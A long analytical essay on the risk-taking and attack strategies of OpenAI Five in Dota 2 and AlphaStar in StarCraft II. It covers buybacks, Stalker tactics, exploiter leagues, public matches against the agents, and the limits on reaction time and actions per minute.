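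By April 2019 the agent usually started with two heroes in each side lane and one in the middle, as human teams do, but it then moved them around far more than human teams do. Dotabuff's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI* (2019) found from replays of the games against OG that heroes began looking for attacks in other lanes as soon as they reached level three. When one hero leaves a pair, the partner still collects the experience in that lane, and the hero who left can turn a two-against-two fight elsewhere into three against two. A kill usually earns more than the price of the scroll used to teleport there, but a failed attack wastes the scroll and the travel time and leaves the partner outnumbered.

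This movement gave all five heroes enough money to fight early. The Game Haus' *DOTA 2* (2019) reported a gap of just over 7,000 gold between the agent's richest and poorest heroes at the end of the first game, against more than 18,000 for OG. Berner and colleagues remarked that the agent learned to concentrate its resources more than its earlier versions had, but it still spread them more widely than a human team.

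A team with five moderately rich heroes is at a disadvantage in a long game against a team with one very rich hero. A Dotabuff reader objected that the plan worked only because the pool of 17 had no heroes who can hold off a push alone while a teammate farms. This is plausible, but none of OpenAI Five's matches tested it.

Attacking with a badly wounded hero is riskier, and human players tend to retreat. Berner and colleagues thought the agent was very good at judging when such an attack was worth it. In one fight against OG, its Crystal Maiden was surrounded and had less than 10% of her health when she used her strongest spell. Her teammates arrived, and OG lost three heroes while OpenAI Five lost one. Her chance of escaping was probably small already, so staying to cast the spell may have added little risk. But The Game Haus chose that fight because it went well, and no one has published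 how many similar attacks failed.

The agent also used items and powerful spells more readily than people do. Some spells take minutes to recharge, so a player who casts one now may not have it for a better fight a minute later. But waiting reduces the number of casts. A spell that recharges in two minutes can be cast about 20 times in 40 minutes, but only about 13 times if the player waits an extra minute each time, so each delayed cast has to achieve about 50% more. Early in the game, the agent had little reason to save single-use items such as healing potions, because a hand-written script bought a replacement whenever the agent used one.

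Some choices that viewers credited to the agent were also scripted. OpenAI had fixed the order in which heroes improved their spells, including an aggressive order that another Dotabuff reader admired, in which Viper, a hero with poisonous attacks, learned a spell for killing before one for farming.

### The two games against OG

For the first game, OG chose heroes to exploit OpenAI Five's supposed weakness against ganks and unpredictable play. Topias "Topson" Taavitsainen took Riki, a hero who can turn invisible, to the middle lane. Sébastien "Ceb" Debs used Viper to intercept the agent's soldiers before they reached the front.

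The agent periodically announced its estimated chance of winning. OG's first pick, Earthshaker, raised the estimate from about 53% to 65%, and it reached 67.6% by the end of hero selection. Part of that rise came from the agent's trouble with the geometry of Fissure, one of Earthshaker's spells, which made the hero do badly in its training games. OpenAI had trained the estimate on self-play, so it measured the chance of one copy of the agent beating another, and a human team could play Earthshaker better than a copy did.

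OpenAI Five killed one of OG's heroes within ten seconds of the start of the game, according to The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019), and within minutes it announced an 80% chance of winning. At about five minutes, OG killed three of OpenAI Five's heroes in close succession, and the estimate fell.

The score then stayed close. At 18 minutes OG led by 19 kills to 16, and it had just killed the agent's Sven, a fighter, and destroyed a tower in the top lane. OG's players asked for a new estimate of the agent's chance of winning. Less than a minute later the agent had killed three of OG's heroes in a row, gathered its own heroes in the middle lane and announced that its chance was above 95%. The commentators were baffled, because the game had looked even. In less than two minutes the agent destroyed the middle lane's remaining outer defences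 and both barracks behind them.

That march was aggressive but not very risky, since three of the five defenders were dead. It decided the game, though OG held out until 38:18. OG's captain, Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, said afterwards that he had been sure his team would win.

Berner and colleagues trained small extra networks to predict, from the agent's internal state, whether each hero would soon help destroy a particular building. In several cases the predictions rose for all five heroes, who then attacked together. The agent also abandoned some attacks. When two heroes started on OG's bottom tower and defenders arrived, the prediction fell to zero and the heroes left. In the middle lane, most of the heroes left a tower just before it fell to chase the players who had come to save it. The predictions suggest that the heroes were not just hitting whatever was nearby, but that the agent's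 internal state held at least a short-range plan, which it changed quickly.

The second game was one-sided. OG lost towers within about ten minutes, and by then the agent had four of the five richest heroes in the game. The agent began taking barracks at 17 minutes, and OG gave up at 20:51.

In notes made that day, the pseudonymous writer gwern pointed out that viewers of the series never saw the agent play from far behind, so they could not tell whether it had overcome its 2018 weakness. N0tail thought that OG would win at least one game in five, and would win very reliably after 50 practice games. The researcher Alex Irpan noted that N0tail also saw exploitable flaws in how the agent dealt with areas it could not see.

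### Early buybacks

OpenAI Five's use of buybacks puzzled viewers most. According to Dotabuff, from about level nine it spent gold to revive most of its heroes as soon as they died. Human players usually save that gold for an emergency, and when they buy back early and go off to farm, it is usually a sign of frustration.

A buyback gives the hero more time on the map, but the gold can't go towards items, and the hero can't buy back again for some time. If the hero soon dies again, the team has spent the gold and is still a hero short. Dotabuff argued that buying back suited OpenAI Five because its gold was evenly spread, so no single buyback cost too much, and because most of its heroes could clear groups of soldiers quickly and start earning again. The team kept its lead in experience and could always fight with five heroes.

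Until 14 December 2018, a hand-written rule controlled OpenAI Five's buybacks. The rule therefore made any buybacks at The International, while the agent had learned the habit it showed in the games against OG. When OpenAI first let the agent control buybacks, it used them worse than the rule had, then adapted its whole strategy to games in which both sides misused them, and its skill fell. OpenAI then gave the agent control in a growing share of training games, slowing the increase whenever skill dropped.

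Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote during the first game that he had seen this pattern in test games: "the bots buy back, the humans laugh, and then the humans lose". He added that it was hard to know whether it would happen again. Player.One's *AI Sweeps TI8 Champion OG* (2019) reported his explanation that the agent generally favoured tactics with short-term gains. The Verge's report, reprinted in Eloti Designs' *OpenAI’s Dota 2 AI steamrolls world champion e-sports team with back-to-back victories*, treated the buybacks as a sign of poor long-term planning. Engadget's *AI defeated a top-tier 'Dota 2' esports team* attributed the agent's win mainly to its initial bets paying off.

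Upcomer's *OpenAI Five defeat Dota 2 champions OG in showmatch* described OpenAI Five's buybacks as a way to keep up the pressure. Irpan thought that the buybacks might be valuable, or that the agent might just be playing oddly and winning anyway.

The charge of short-sightedness is weak because the agent's reward horizon was 14 minutes by then, and the benefits Dotabuff described, such as a lead in experience, build up over much of a game. But two wins aren't enough evidence that the buybacks helped. The agent's rating rose faster around the time it took control of them, and Berner and colleagues suspect a connection. However, OpenAI moved to a major new version of Dota within a week, and the rating measured the agent only against other programs. A direct test would match the agent against a copy that saved its gold, but OpenAI published no such comparison.

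Dotabuff suggested that people try the agent's tactics. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, in which human Go players improved by learning from the creative moves of superhuman programs. In Dota, a semi-professional who tested OpenAI's one-on-one bot in 2017 had already used a strategy he learned from it to surprise the top player Artour "Arteezy" Babaev.

There is no good evidence that professionals copied the agent's buybacks. OG is an obvious candidate because it won The International again in August 2019, four months after losing to the agent, and WIN.gg's *OG wins The International 2019, becomes first repeat TI champion* described its play in one game of the final as loose and aggressive. But in Dot Esports' *KuroKy reveals how N0tail and OG ‘stole’ their playstyle*, N0tail credited another human team, Team Liquid, for the fast style behind both of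 OG's championships. Dotabuff also found it ironic that OG, of all teams, had lost to buybacks, which suggests that OG was known for its own buybacks.

Even a rise in early buybacks would be hard to interpret, because the penalty for buying back changed between the 2018 and 2019 championships. GosuGamers' *The International 2019 TI9 throwback meta analysis* reports that a hero who bought back used to face an extra wait at its next death equal to 25% of the time it had skipped. The new rule made the extra wait a flat 25 seconds. This raised the penalty from 5 seconds to 25 for a hero who skipped 20 seconds, and lowered it for one who skipped more than 100. The new rule therefore discouraged the early buybacks that OpenAI Five favoured and encouraged late ones, regardless of what players had learned from watching the agent.

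### Bait and the Divine Rapier

An action that looks like a mistake can be a sound risk against some opponents. *More on Dota 2* (OpenAI, 2017) describes a test of a new version of OpenAI's one-on-one bot, a few hours before it was due to play Arteezy. The bot lost a lot of health as soon as the first soldiers met. The developers considered going back to an older version, then noticed that the new one played superbly afterwards. It was baiting its opponents, which were copies of itself, into attacking too eagerly.

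The bot gave up health to gain an advantage, so the habit was not reckless against those copies. It depended on the copies making a mistake, and further self-play removed it as the bot learned to counter the trick. A careful human might never have fallen for it, so OpenAI had an older version play the opening moments. The team finished joining the two versions 20 minutes before Arteezy arrived, and the bot won all ten games against him.

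Two days earlier, the professional Pajkatt had baited the bot into a fight and then healed with a magic wand, an item he had bought unusually early. The bot was generally good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never met an opponent with an early wand, so it misjudged the odds and attacked. OpenAI added that set of items to the bot's training.

The Divine Rapier, a powerful item that a hero drops on death, caused a different kind of error. Rerun's skill fell as its heroes began to use the item, but kept rising when OpenAI repeated the experiment without it. OpenAI measured skill against fixed opponents, so tougher opposition can't explain the fall. Play with the Rapier was reckless in the strict sense, since it lowered the chance of winning, but it need not reflect a preference for risk. A script with random variations chose which items the heroes bought, and the agent decided only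 how to fight with them. If Berner and colleagues are right that the Rapier made rewards too noisy to learn from, the agent had trouble telling good risks from bad ones.

The match against OG did not test this further. Upcomer reported that the match rules barred Rapiers, although Berner and colleagues do not list the ban among their restrictions.

### How the public beat it

A few days after OpenAI Five beat OG, OpenAI let anyone play against the agent to find out whether people could beat it reliably. There was reason to expect that they could, because some visitors to The International in 2017 had beaten the one-on-one bot, which played more than 1,000 games there. Some won by luring long trains of enemy soldiers around the map until the bot's tower fell, and others by buying items that made them faster and scoring a quick kill.

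In this public Arena, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against OpenAI Five. They abandoned 3,140, some straight after choosing heroes, and won 42 of the rest, or about 1%.

Twenty-nine teams beat OpenAI Five at least once. The Game Haus reported that only four won more than once and only two more than twice, so 25 teams won a single game, two won twice, and the last two won 13 between them. Luck is unlikely to explain those 13 wins. At a 1% chance per game, they would take about 1,300 games on average, or 650 for each team. The Arena was open for 78 hours, long enough for each team to play only about 230 games of 20 minutes without a break. Either the two teams were much stronger than the rest or they had found a weakness they could exploit repeatedly.

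Berner and colleagues do not explain how any of the 29 teams won. N0tail's remark about unseen areas suggests one possible method. Another is split pushing, in which fast heroes avoid the main group and attack undefended buildings elsewhere. A commenter on gwern's notes called split pushing the usual answer to the agent's early pushes, but thought the pool of 17 heroes lacked the ones best suited to it.

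## How AlphaStar attacked

AlphaStar usually attacked early and kept attacking, but it seldom relied on a single attack to win. After his five losses, MaNa said that human opponents mostly commit to an attack or a defence, whereas AlphaStar always kept an economy that let it keep playing if the attack failed. This made its style less risky than it looked, at least for a player who could control units as well as AlphaStar did.

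### The games of December 2018

TLO and MaNa each played five games, all Protoss against Protoss on a single map. They faced a different agent each game, so they could not rely on habits they had spotted in an earlier opponent. DeepMind drew the agents from the mixture of league members that was hardest to exploit. MaNa thought AlphaStar's biggest advantage was that he did not know what was coming.

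The games against TLO were varied. Gwern's notes on the broadcast list one win with Carriers, which are large warships, and another with masses of Disruptors. A Disruptor fires a ball of energy that damages everything near it when it bursts, including its owner's soldiers. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on the website of the players' team, Team Liquid, listed this self-inflicted damage among AlphaStar's questionable decisions. Oriol Vinyals, who led the project with David Silver, explained that one agent earned 1 point for an ordinary win and 2 for a win in which it had built at least one Disruptor. The bonus gave that agent a reason to build one Disruptor, but it does not explain why an agent built 18 in one game.

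Against MaNa, the agents relied more on Stalkers, which are among the first combat units a Protoss player can build. Stalkers shoot ground and air targets from a distance, and their Blink ability lets them jump a short distance instantly. Irpan (2019) summarized the plan as building many Stalkers with a few supporting units, harassing the enemy army from the sides until it was weak enough, and then attacking with everything. In Irpan's view, AlphaStar took these tactics further than people had, though they were not entirely new.

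Before any fighting began, MaNa saw that AlphaStar had many Gateways, the buildings that produce basic soldiers, and had invested almost nothing in better technology. A human who plays this way usually plans to win or lose the game with a single attack, so MaNa feared losing within the next minute. He defended too heavily and neglected his own economy.

Gwern noted that people described the fifth game as especially bizarre. AlphaStar put up production buildings close to MaNa's base, a tactic players call a proxy, so that reinforcements could reach the fight quickly. One viewer of the replay thought a lone building in front of MaNa's base kept his Stalkers busy while the proxy went up. Meanwhile, the buildings at AlphaStar's own base suggested a peaceful expansion. A simpler explanation than deliberate deception is that opponents in training may also have wasted time on such a building, so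 placing one would have won games.

Human players also questioned where AlphaStar fought. Attacking up a ramp is usually a mistake between equal armies, because the attackers can't see what is at the top and arrive a few at a time, while the defenders can all shoot at once. AlphaStar did it readily and still won all ten games, but TLO thought the agents weren't careful enough around ramps and narrow passages. He found them particularly weak against Force Fields, temporary barriers that can cut an army in two.

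### Extra workers

AlphaStar kept building workers after most people would stop. Up to 16 workers can mine a base's minerals at full efficiency. Another eight can mine there, but each brings in less. Irpan pointed out that players often stop before a base is full, while AlphaStar continued even when this delayed its second base.

The extra workers protect a player's income against raids. If a raid kills four workers, a player who had 16 loses a quarter of their mineral income, while a player who had 20 still has 16 and loses only the small amount the extra four were bringing in. In exchange, the player has to spend minerals on four more workers and build a second base later. Irpan thought this a reasonable strategy, and the surplus was sometimes small. In the fourth game against MaNa, a viewer counted 48 workers on AlphaStar's two bases, four more than the 44 that could gather minerals and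 gas efficiently.

Raids on workers were common in the league where AlphaStar trained. DeepMind lists building extra workers alongside Oracle raids among the strategies that replaced early rushes. An agent that often faced such raids had good reason to build extra workers, though they would be less useful against a human opponent who rarely raids.

MaNa copied AlphaStar's idea of producing workers constantly in the live game of January 2019. He felt that it had worked well, though he could not yet say whether it was right in general.

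### Two fights against MaNa

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, went through the fight that probably decided the second game against MaNa. AlphaStar had Stalkers and Phoenixes, fast aircraft that can lift a ground unit into the air and hold it there. The attack on MaNa's base combined several kinds of command:

1. AlphaStar moved its soldiers in as a tight group and steered them around the spots where they would have been most vulnerable.
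2. It concentrated fire on MaNa's most vulnerable units. A wounded soldier shoots as hard as a healthy one, so killing one reduces the return fire more than wounding two.
3. It lifted other units off the ground, where they could not fight.
4. Once most of MaNa's soldiers were dead, it turned some of its own on his workers, which made the losses harder to replace.
5. It also sent a few commands back to its own base to keep production going.

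Professionals do all of these things, but it is hard to do them within the same few seconds without a misplaced click. AlphaStar's command rate peaked in this fight.

The best-remembered Stalker fight came in the fourth game. MaNa had built Immortals, heavily armoured walkers that normally beat Stalkers. A human player who saw them coming would have switched to other units. AlphaStar attacked with Stalkers anyway, in three groups that struck MaNa's army from different sides and then withdrew. If the Immortals turned on one group, that group could jump out of range while the others attacked. AlphaStar wore the Immortals down this way until none were left, and MaNa lost the game.

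A human player can look at only one part of the map at a time, and so could have closely controlled at most one of the three groups. AlphaStar could see all three at once. Irpan was more impressed by its judgement of when to advance and retreat than by its speed, but suspected that an army of mostly Stalkers might work only with superhuman control.

### Why pulling back changes the result

In an invented example of how much retreating can matter, four Stalkers attack five enemy units. Each unit fires once per round and dies after four hits, and each side concentrates on one target at a time.

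If the Stalkers stay and fight, they fire four shots in the first round, then three, two and one as they die. Those ten hits kill two enemies and wound a third. If each Stalker instead jumps out of range and stops shooting as soon as it has taken its third hit, the group fires four shots, then three, then one. Those eight hits also kill two enemies.

| | Stalkers lost | Enemies lost |
|---|---|---|
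| Every Stalker fights to the death | 4 | 2 |
| Each Stalker leaves after its third hit | 0 | 2 |

The benefit grows if the Stalkers come back. An energy shield provides half of a Stalker's toughness, and it recharges after several seconds away from the fight. In the example, all four Stalkers can return able to survive two more hits each, and they now face three enemies instead of five. A second raid kills two more and a third kills the last, so the four Stalkers have beaten five enemies without losing any of their own.

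The example assumes that every retreat succeeds and that the enemy can't give chase. A player who orders a retreat a moment too late loses the Stalker, and one who is late every time gets the result in the first row of the table. An attack that is sound for a player who retreats units in time is therefore reckless for one who can't, even with the same armies. AlphaStar learned when to attack from games in which it could time retreats this precisely, so its judgement would have fitted its own abilities rather than those of the people watching.

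MaNa said AlphaStar won the fight whenever the two armies were of similar size, and that its unit control was the main reason for its victories. A reader of Team Liquid's report guessed from watching that this advantage was equivalent to having an army 10 to 20% larger. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, TLO said AlphaStar's early style had been "a little bit degenerate", because one favoured unit and one perfectly executed attack often ended the game.

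### How MaNa won the live game

In January 2019 MaNa played a new AlphaStar agent, which had to move a camera around the map as people do. According to Brown in *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is one of the world's best StarCraft 2 Protoss*, AlphaStar had the stronger start. Its early raids on MaNa's workers succeeded, and viewers thought it had the better income and the larger army.

MaNa then loaded two Immortals into a Warp Prism, a flying transport, and sent them to AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar brought its whole army home, and the transport flew out of sight. Each time the transport returned, AlphaStar brought the army back again. A human player would probably have left a few Stalkers at home and attacked with the rest, or built a Phoenix to shoot the transport down. AlphaStar kept building Oracles, which can't shoot at aircraft.

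MaNa risked only one transport and two Immortals to keep AlphaStar's army, which might have beaten him, walking back and forth. He used that time to build a large force of Immortals. By then AlphaStar had more bases, but it had not upgraded its units' weapons and still relied on Stalkers, which were not enough this time.

Korzekwa considers three explanations. The agent may have struggled with the camera, it may have had too little training, or all the agents may have had flaws that MaNa had not found before. Korzekwa thinks the first two mattered most. The agent seemed less willing than earlier ones to split its army, which is consistent with trouble watching two places at once. It also had only seven days of training, about as much as the agents that beat TLO, and those agents had lost 94% of their training games against the ones that later beat MaNa.

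The camera explains less well why the agent responded the same way to every raid, or why it never built a Phoenix. AlphaStar's network had a memory of the game so far, but it did not learn during play. If it had not learned in training to respond differently to a returning transport, it would respond to the last raid as it had to the first. An agent could learn to defend only against tactics that other agents used, and Korzekwa could not tell whether any of them had ever harassed in this way. MaNa also thought that AlphaStar was, more generally, too stubborn about winning with basic units.

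One game isn't enough to separate these causes, but it does show that the agent's aggression depended on not having to defend. A small threat at home stopped it from attacking even while it was ahead.

### On the ladder

In the summer of 2019 AlphaStar moved to Battle.net's ranking system, which players call the ladder. Its accounts were anonymous, but players learned to recognise them in replays because the agents used no control groups, the hotkeys that people assign to sets of units. Korzekwa estimates that accounts that looked like AlphaStar won about 90 to 95% of their early games.

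The agents seem to have been best at choosing their fights. In DeepMind's October 2019 post, TLO said the system knew exactly when to engage and disengage, and viewers of the replays also singled this out. The same skill had made the Stalker raids work, though the agents now played under a tighter limit on actions.

In the losses that Korzekwa describes, agents suspected of being AlphaStar trapped themselves in their own base with buildings, crowded their soldiers into a dangerous bottleneck to reach one well-placed enemy, and stuck to a failing plan. A viewer of one long game complained that AlphaStar, playing Terran, kept chasing small groups of Zerglings, which are cheap and very fast, and walked into the same kind of trap several times. In such games AlphaStar's readiness to attack was a weakness, because opponents could use it to lure its army where they wanted it.

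Some of AlphaStar's oddest behaviour came when it was losing badly. The Dutch streamer Lowko was beating an opponent he later identified as AlphaStar when the opponent lifted its buildings off the ground, as Terran players can, and dropped workers into his base to fight his units. A person would normally have conceded. AlphaStar was trained without discounting, so a loss counted the same whether it came early or late, and desperate moves were worth trying if they gave it even a tiny chance of recovering.

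It is harder to say how the agents typically opened or when they first attacked. Vinyals and colleagues released the replays, but their paper reports ratings and unit counts, not openings or attack times by race. They do give each race's rating after imitation and after full training:

| Race | After imitation | Final | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 | 2,668 |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 | 2,101 |
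| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 | 2,291 |

The Terran agent was the best imitator, but the Protoss agent gained the most from reinforcement learning and finished highest. The Protoss agent also won every game against Terran opponents, though it probably played only about ten, since the final version played 30 games with each race. These results measure strength and give little evidence about style. The Zerg agent issued more commands than the other two, but human Zerg players also issue more than Terran and Protoss players.

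### Exploiters and early all-in attacks

An all-in is an attack that uses up so much of a player's economy that the player usually loses the game if it fails. Examples include the cannon rushes of the first league and a rush with Dark Templar, invisible soldiers that an opponent can't target without a detector. Both fell out of use, probably because other agents learned to survive them and an all-in usually loses when the opponent expects it.

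In the final league, each race had one main exploiter, which trained only against the main agents. When it could beat all three of them more than 70% of the time, or when it reached its time limit, the league kept a frozen copy and reset the exploiter to the imitation-only agent it started from. Each race also had two league exploiters, which trained to find strategies that no agent in the league could beat. After saving a copy of a league exploiter, the league reset it only a quarter of the time.

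This arrangement suits all-in attacks. An exploiter had limited time to find a strategy, and the strategy did not have to hold up against everyone, so an early attack that the main agents could not yet stop would do very well. Vinyals and colleagues say that exploiters could quickly discover specialist strategies that were not necessarily robust, and their charts show that exploiters went through different mixes of units much faster than the main agents did. Cannon rushes were probably among the attacks that the exploiters found, but this is not certain because the paper does not name them.

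TLO showed Rock Paper Shotgun a game in which AlphaStar used a single unit to plug the gap it had left in a wall of buildings. Vinyals credited this defensive habit to reinforcement learning in general and especially to the exploiters, since an exploiter would probably have slipped through any hole.

To measure what the exploiters contributed, Vinyals and colleagues trained smaller leagues on one map with Protoss only:

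| League | Main agents' rating | Performance of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

The scores in the last column compare whole leagues, with each league using the mixture of its agents that is hardest to exploit. Adding exploiters improved this score far more than it improved the rating, as one would expect if exploiters mainly helped by removing weaknesses.

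An agent trained by plain self-play, only against its current self, forgot how to beat some of its old opponents, and an opponent using an old rush could have exploited this. The agent reached a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 of an agent that also trained against past opponents. But it won an average of only 46% of games against its most difficult past version, compared with about 70% for the other agent.

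Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles in the full league, in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3 million that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among the main agents alone. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, and the main exploiters did worse as training went on.

The most direct test used opponents that had never played in the league. Vinyals and colleagues picked 17 strategies by hand, including a cannon rush and an early attack with flying units, and trained a separate agent to follow each one. The main agents played 160 games against each. According to the paper's text, the main agents did better against these opponents as training progressed.

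The caption of the matching chart seems to contradict this. It describes the rising line as the share of the 17 agents that beat the main agents in more than half of the games, which would mean that the league was getting worse, but it also calls the rise a sign of robustness. The wording is probably reversed, and the line probably shows the share of agents that the main agents beat.

Even on that reading, the test could only show whether AlphaStar survived unfamiliar openings, because each of the 17 strategies was a plan for what to build. It was not designed to show how the agents responded when an opponent kept sending the same transport, or used a few Zerglings to lead AlphaStar's army around the map. The ladder games suggest that the league had prepared the agents better for a surprising opening than for an opponent who found a bad habit and kept exploiting it.

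### Human openings or reinforcement learning?

AlphaStar may have attacked early partly because the people it imitated did, since it learned its openings from them. In December 2018, MaNa was surprised by how human its style was. AlphaStar even kept some human habits that were of no use to it. It never clicked on anything by accident, yet one viewer noticed that the ladder agents destroyed small objects on the ground outside their base, which people do to avoid clicking on them by accident in a later fight.

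But imitation also seems to have held early aggression back. In January 2019, Vinyals said that training on human games had so far been the only way to keep agents from being drawn to early attacks, such as all-ins and worker rushes. Reinforcement learning alone thus led to more early aggression than people show. DeepMind's explanation of why it needed exploiters suggests a reason. Simple reinforcement learning concentrates on the strategies that are easier to improve, and the rest fall out of use. A rush is short and needs few kinds of unit, so it is probably one of the easier ones.

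The league then had the opposite effect, by making the crudest rushes fail. In December 2018, AlphaStar relied on steady pressure with Stalkers, backed by plenty of workers. Human players already used Stalkers and raided workers, but they did not normally send Stalkers into an army of Immortals. That plan made sense only with AlphaStar's control, so reinforcement learning is its more likely source. By October 2019, another professional, Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, thought AlphaStar's strategies and style were entirely its own.

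Vinyals and colleagues tested how removing human data changed the agents' strength, but did not report how it changed the number or timing of their attacks. They did put both the imitation-only agents and the fully trained ones on the ladder. Comparing when the first attack came in each set of games would show whether reinforcement learning had made AlphaStar more aggressive than the people it first learned to imitate.

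## How the limits on reaction time and action rate worked

Both agents learned to attack under limits on their speed, so the limits affected which attacks were worth making. OpenAI limited how often OpenAI Five observed the game and how soon its orders took effect, but set no separate cap on its action rate. DeepMind capped AlphaStar's action rate and later made it use a camera view, but let it choose how long to wait between observations.

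### OpenAI Five, frame by frame

Dota runs at 30 frames a second, so each frame lasts about 33 milliseconds. A program could in principle give an order on every frame, or 1,800 a minute. Berner and colleagues let OpenAI Five observe and act only on every fourth frame, a method called frameskip. Each group of four frames made up one step of 0.133 seconds, which is also the step used in the formula for the reward horizon.

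The agent's orders also arrived one step late. When the agent received an observation, the game did not stop to wait for its answer. The engine ran on for four more frames while the network worked, and only then did the order reach the game. The total delay therefore depended on when in the step something happened:

| Frames until the agent's next observation | Frames until its order arrives | Total frames | Delay |
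|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 167 ms |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 200 ms |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 233 ms |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 267 ms |

An event is equally likely to fall on any of the four frames, so the average delay is 6.5 frames, or 217 milliseconds. Three of the four delays are shorter than the typical human reaction time of 250 milliseconds, and Berner and colleagues think people probably take longer than that during an actual game of Dota. The table gives the earliest possible response, but the agent could respond later.

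OpenAI let the agent time its orders more finely by choosing which frame within each step an action would take effect on. The agent did not learn to use this option, and acting at the start of the step worked better. *Thoughts on Esport AIs* (2018), a blog post, credited OpenAI Five with consistently perfect timing to the frame. The option made such timing possible, but in practice the agent acted at fixed intervals of four frames.

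### From 80 to 200 milliseconds

OpenAI Five had reacted much faster in its first public games, taking about 82 milliseconds on average, with a range from 33 to 133. In June 2018, Greg Brockman explained this figure in The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2*, comparing the agent to a player who opens their eyes only every fourth frame. It saw an event 1.5 frames late on average and could respond one frame later, for a total of 2.5 frames.

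In July, before the match against casters and former professionals, OpenAI announced that it had raised OpenAI Five's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds. It called the new figure "much closer to human level" and had seen no sign that the change affected how the agent played.

The averages before and after, 2.5 and 6.5 frames, differ by four frames, which is one step. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI introduced the one-step lag that July and rounded 217 milliseconds down to 200, though it did not say so. If so, the change that made the agent's reactions roughly human also reduced the computation needed for training. OpenAI announced the change as a move towards human reactions, while Berner and colleagues explain the lag as a way to save computation and treat the slower reactions as a drawback.

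Running the game and the network in parallel on two computers saved time. If the game needs 10 milliseconds to run four frames and the network needs 10 to choose an action, a step takes 20 milliseconds when they take turns but only 10 when they run in parallel. The same machines can then play twice as many training games in the same time.

According to Berner and colleagues, frameskip was meant from the start both to speed up the game and to bring the agent's reaction times closer to those of humans. It also reduced the number of decisions in a 45-minute game from 81,000 to about 20,000.

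The longer delay mattered only for very fast events. If an enemy's spell took effect 150 milliseconds after it became visible, the June version could always respond in time and the later version never could. If the spell took 300 milliseconds, both versions always could, but a person who needs 250 milliseconds to react would have only 50 milliseconds left to choose the right key and press it.

### A ceiling of 450 actions a minute

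At one action per step, each hero could take at most 7.5 actions a second, or 450 a minute. A separate copy of the network controlled each of the five heroes, so the team could take at most 2,250 actions a minute. OpenAI imposed no stricter limit on the action rate.

The agent acted much less often than the limit allowed. *Thoughts on Esport AIs* put its average in the summer of 2018 at about 150 actions a minute, or one action about every three steps. It may have acted faster in short bursts during fights, but no hero could exceed 7.5 actions a second.

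OpenAI also left out items that let a player control several units at once, so each network controlled only one hero. Berner and colleagues cite technical complexity as the reason, rather than fairness or speed.

At every step, each OpenAI Five network received all the information available to its team across the map without moving a camera, while a person has to scroll and click to find it. The Register noted that the agent could also calculate the exact range of its attacks. Berner and colleagues gave it data instead of images because they wanted to study planning, not vision, and because rendering every frame of every training game would have taken many times more computation. They did not think this biased the comparison with people much.

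### The first caps on AlphaStar

Oriol Vinyals set out AlphaStar's limits in January 2019, after DeepMind had broadcast the matches against TLO and MaNa. DeepMind had taken the values from statistics on human play and consulted TLO and Blizzard, the game's publisher. There were four caps, each over a different length of time. A cap of A actions per minute over a window of w seconds allows

$$N = A \times \frac{w}{60}$$

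actions in that window. The last column below shows the most that AlphaStar's later rule, 22 actions in five seconds, would allow over the same periods:

| Window | Cap in January 2019 | Actions allowed | Actions allowed under the later rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 APM | 50 | 22 |
| 15 seconds | 400 APM | 100 | 66 |
| 30 seconds | 320 APM | 160 | 132 |
| 60 seconds | 300 APM | 300 | 264 |

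All four of the January caps applied at once. AlphaStar could take 50 actions in the first five seconds of a fight, but only 50 more in the next ten. Actions above a cap never reached the game, so if the agent issued 80 in the first five seconds, 30 of them had no effect, however useful they would have been.

### Twenty-two actions in five seconds

DeepMind tightened the cap for the ladder games to at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five-second window, a limit Vinyals and colleagues published in October 2019. When Blizzard announced the games, it promised an APM cap and other restrictions that DeepMind had defined with professional players, as quoted in Upcomer's 2019 article *DeepMind AI is joining Starcraft II players on ladder*.

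The new rule cut the five-second allowance by 56% but the one-minute allowance by only 12%, so it mainly restricted bursts, which are most useful in a fight. It had much less effect on the steady work of running an economy. The one-minute allowance may have been lower than 264, because Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that DeepMind also used longer windows to keep the average reasonable, though he did not give their values.

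Software called the monitoring layer enforced the cap by limiting how many of the network's actions reached the game. The agent could not override it. Because the agents trained under the cap, they could learn which orders were worth giving. An agent that used up its allowance on trivial clicks would have no actions left when its army needed to retreat, and would lose more games. Vinyals and colleagues call this an economy of actions, which forces the agent to set priorities.

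The rule allowed AlphaStar to use its actions in bursts. The game advances one step every 45 milliseconds, so an agent that acted at every step would use up all 22 actions in about a second. It could then give no new orders for the next four seconds.

### Why the game could report more than 264

AlphaStar's limit of 22 actions in five seconds equals 264 a minute, but StarCraft's own counter often showed a much higher rate because the two figures measure different things.

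For AlphaStar, one action was a complete order: which units to command, what they should do and where. The game counts the parts separately. Selecting a group of Stalkers counts as one action, and ordering them to attack a particular target counts as two more. DeepMind explained in a footnote that a single agent action could therefore add up to three to the game's count. If every action added three, AlphaStar could reach

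$$22 \times 3 \times 12 = 792 \text{ APM}$$

without breaking the rule. By the same conversion, the January cap of 600 allowed up to 1,800 on the game's counter over five seconds. Viewers who saw AlphaStar pass 1,000 in December's fights were not necessarily watching it break its limit.

Camera movements, by contrast, counted toward AlphaStar's action limit but not toward the game's APM. An agent that moved its camera once a second had 17 other actions left in each five-second window, which could add at most 612 to the APM counter.

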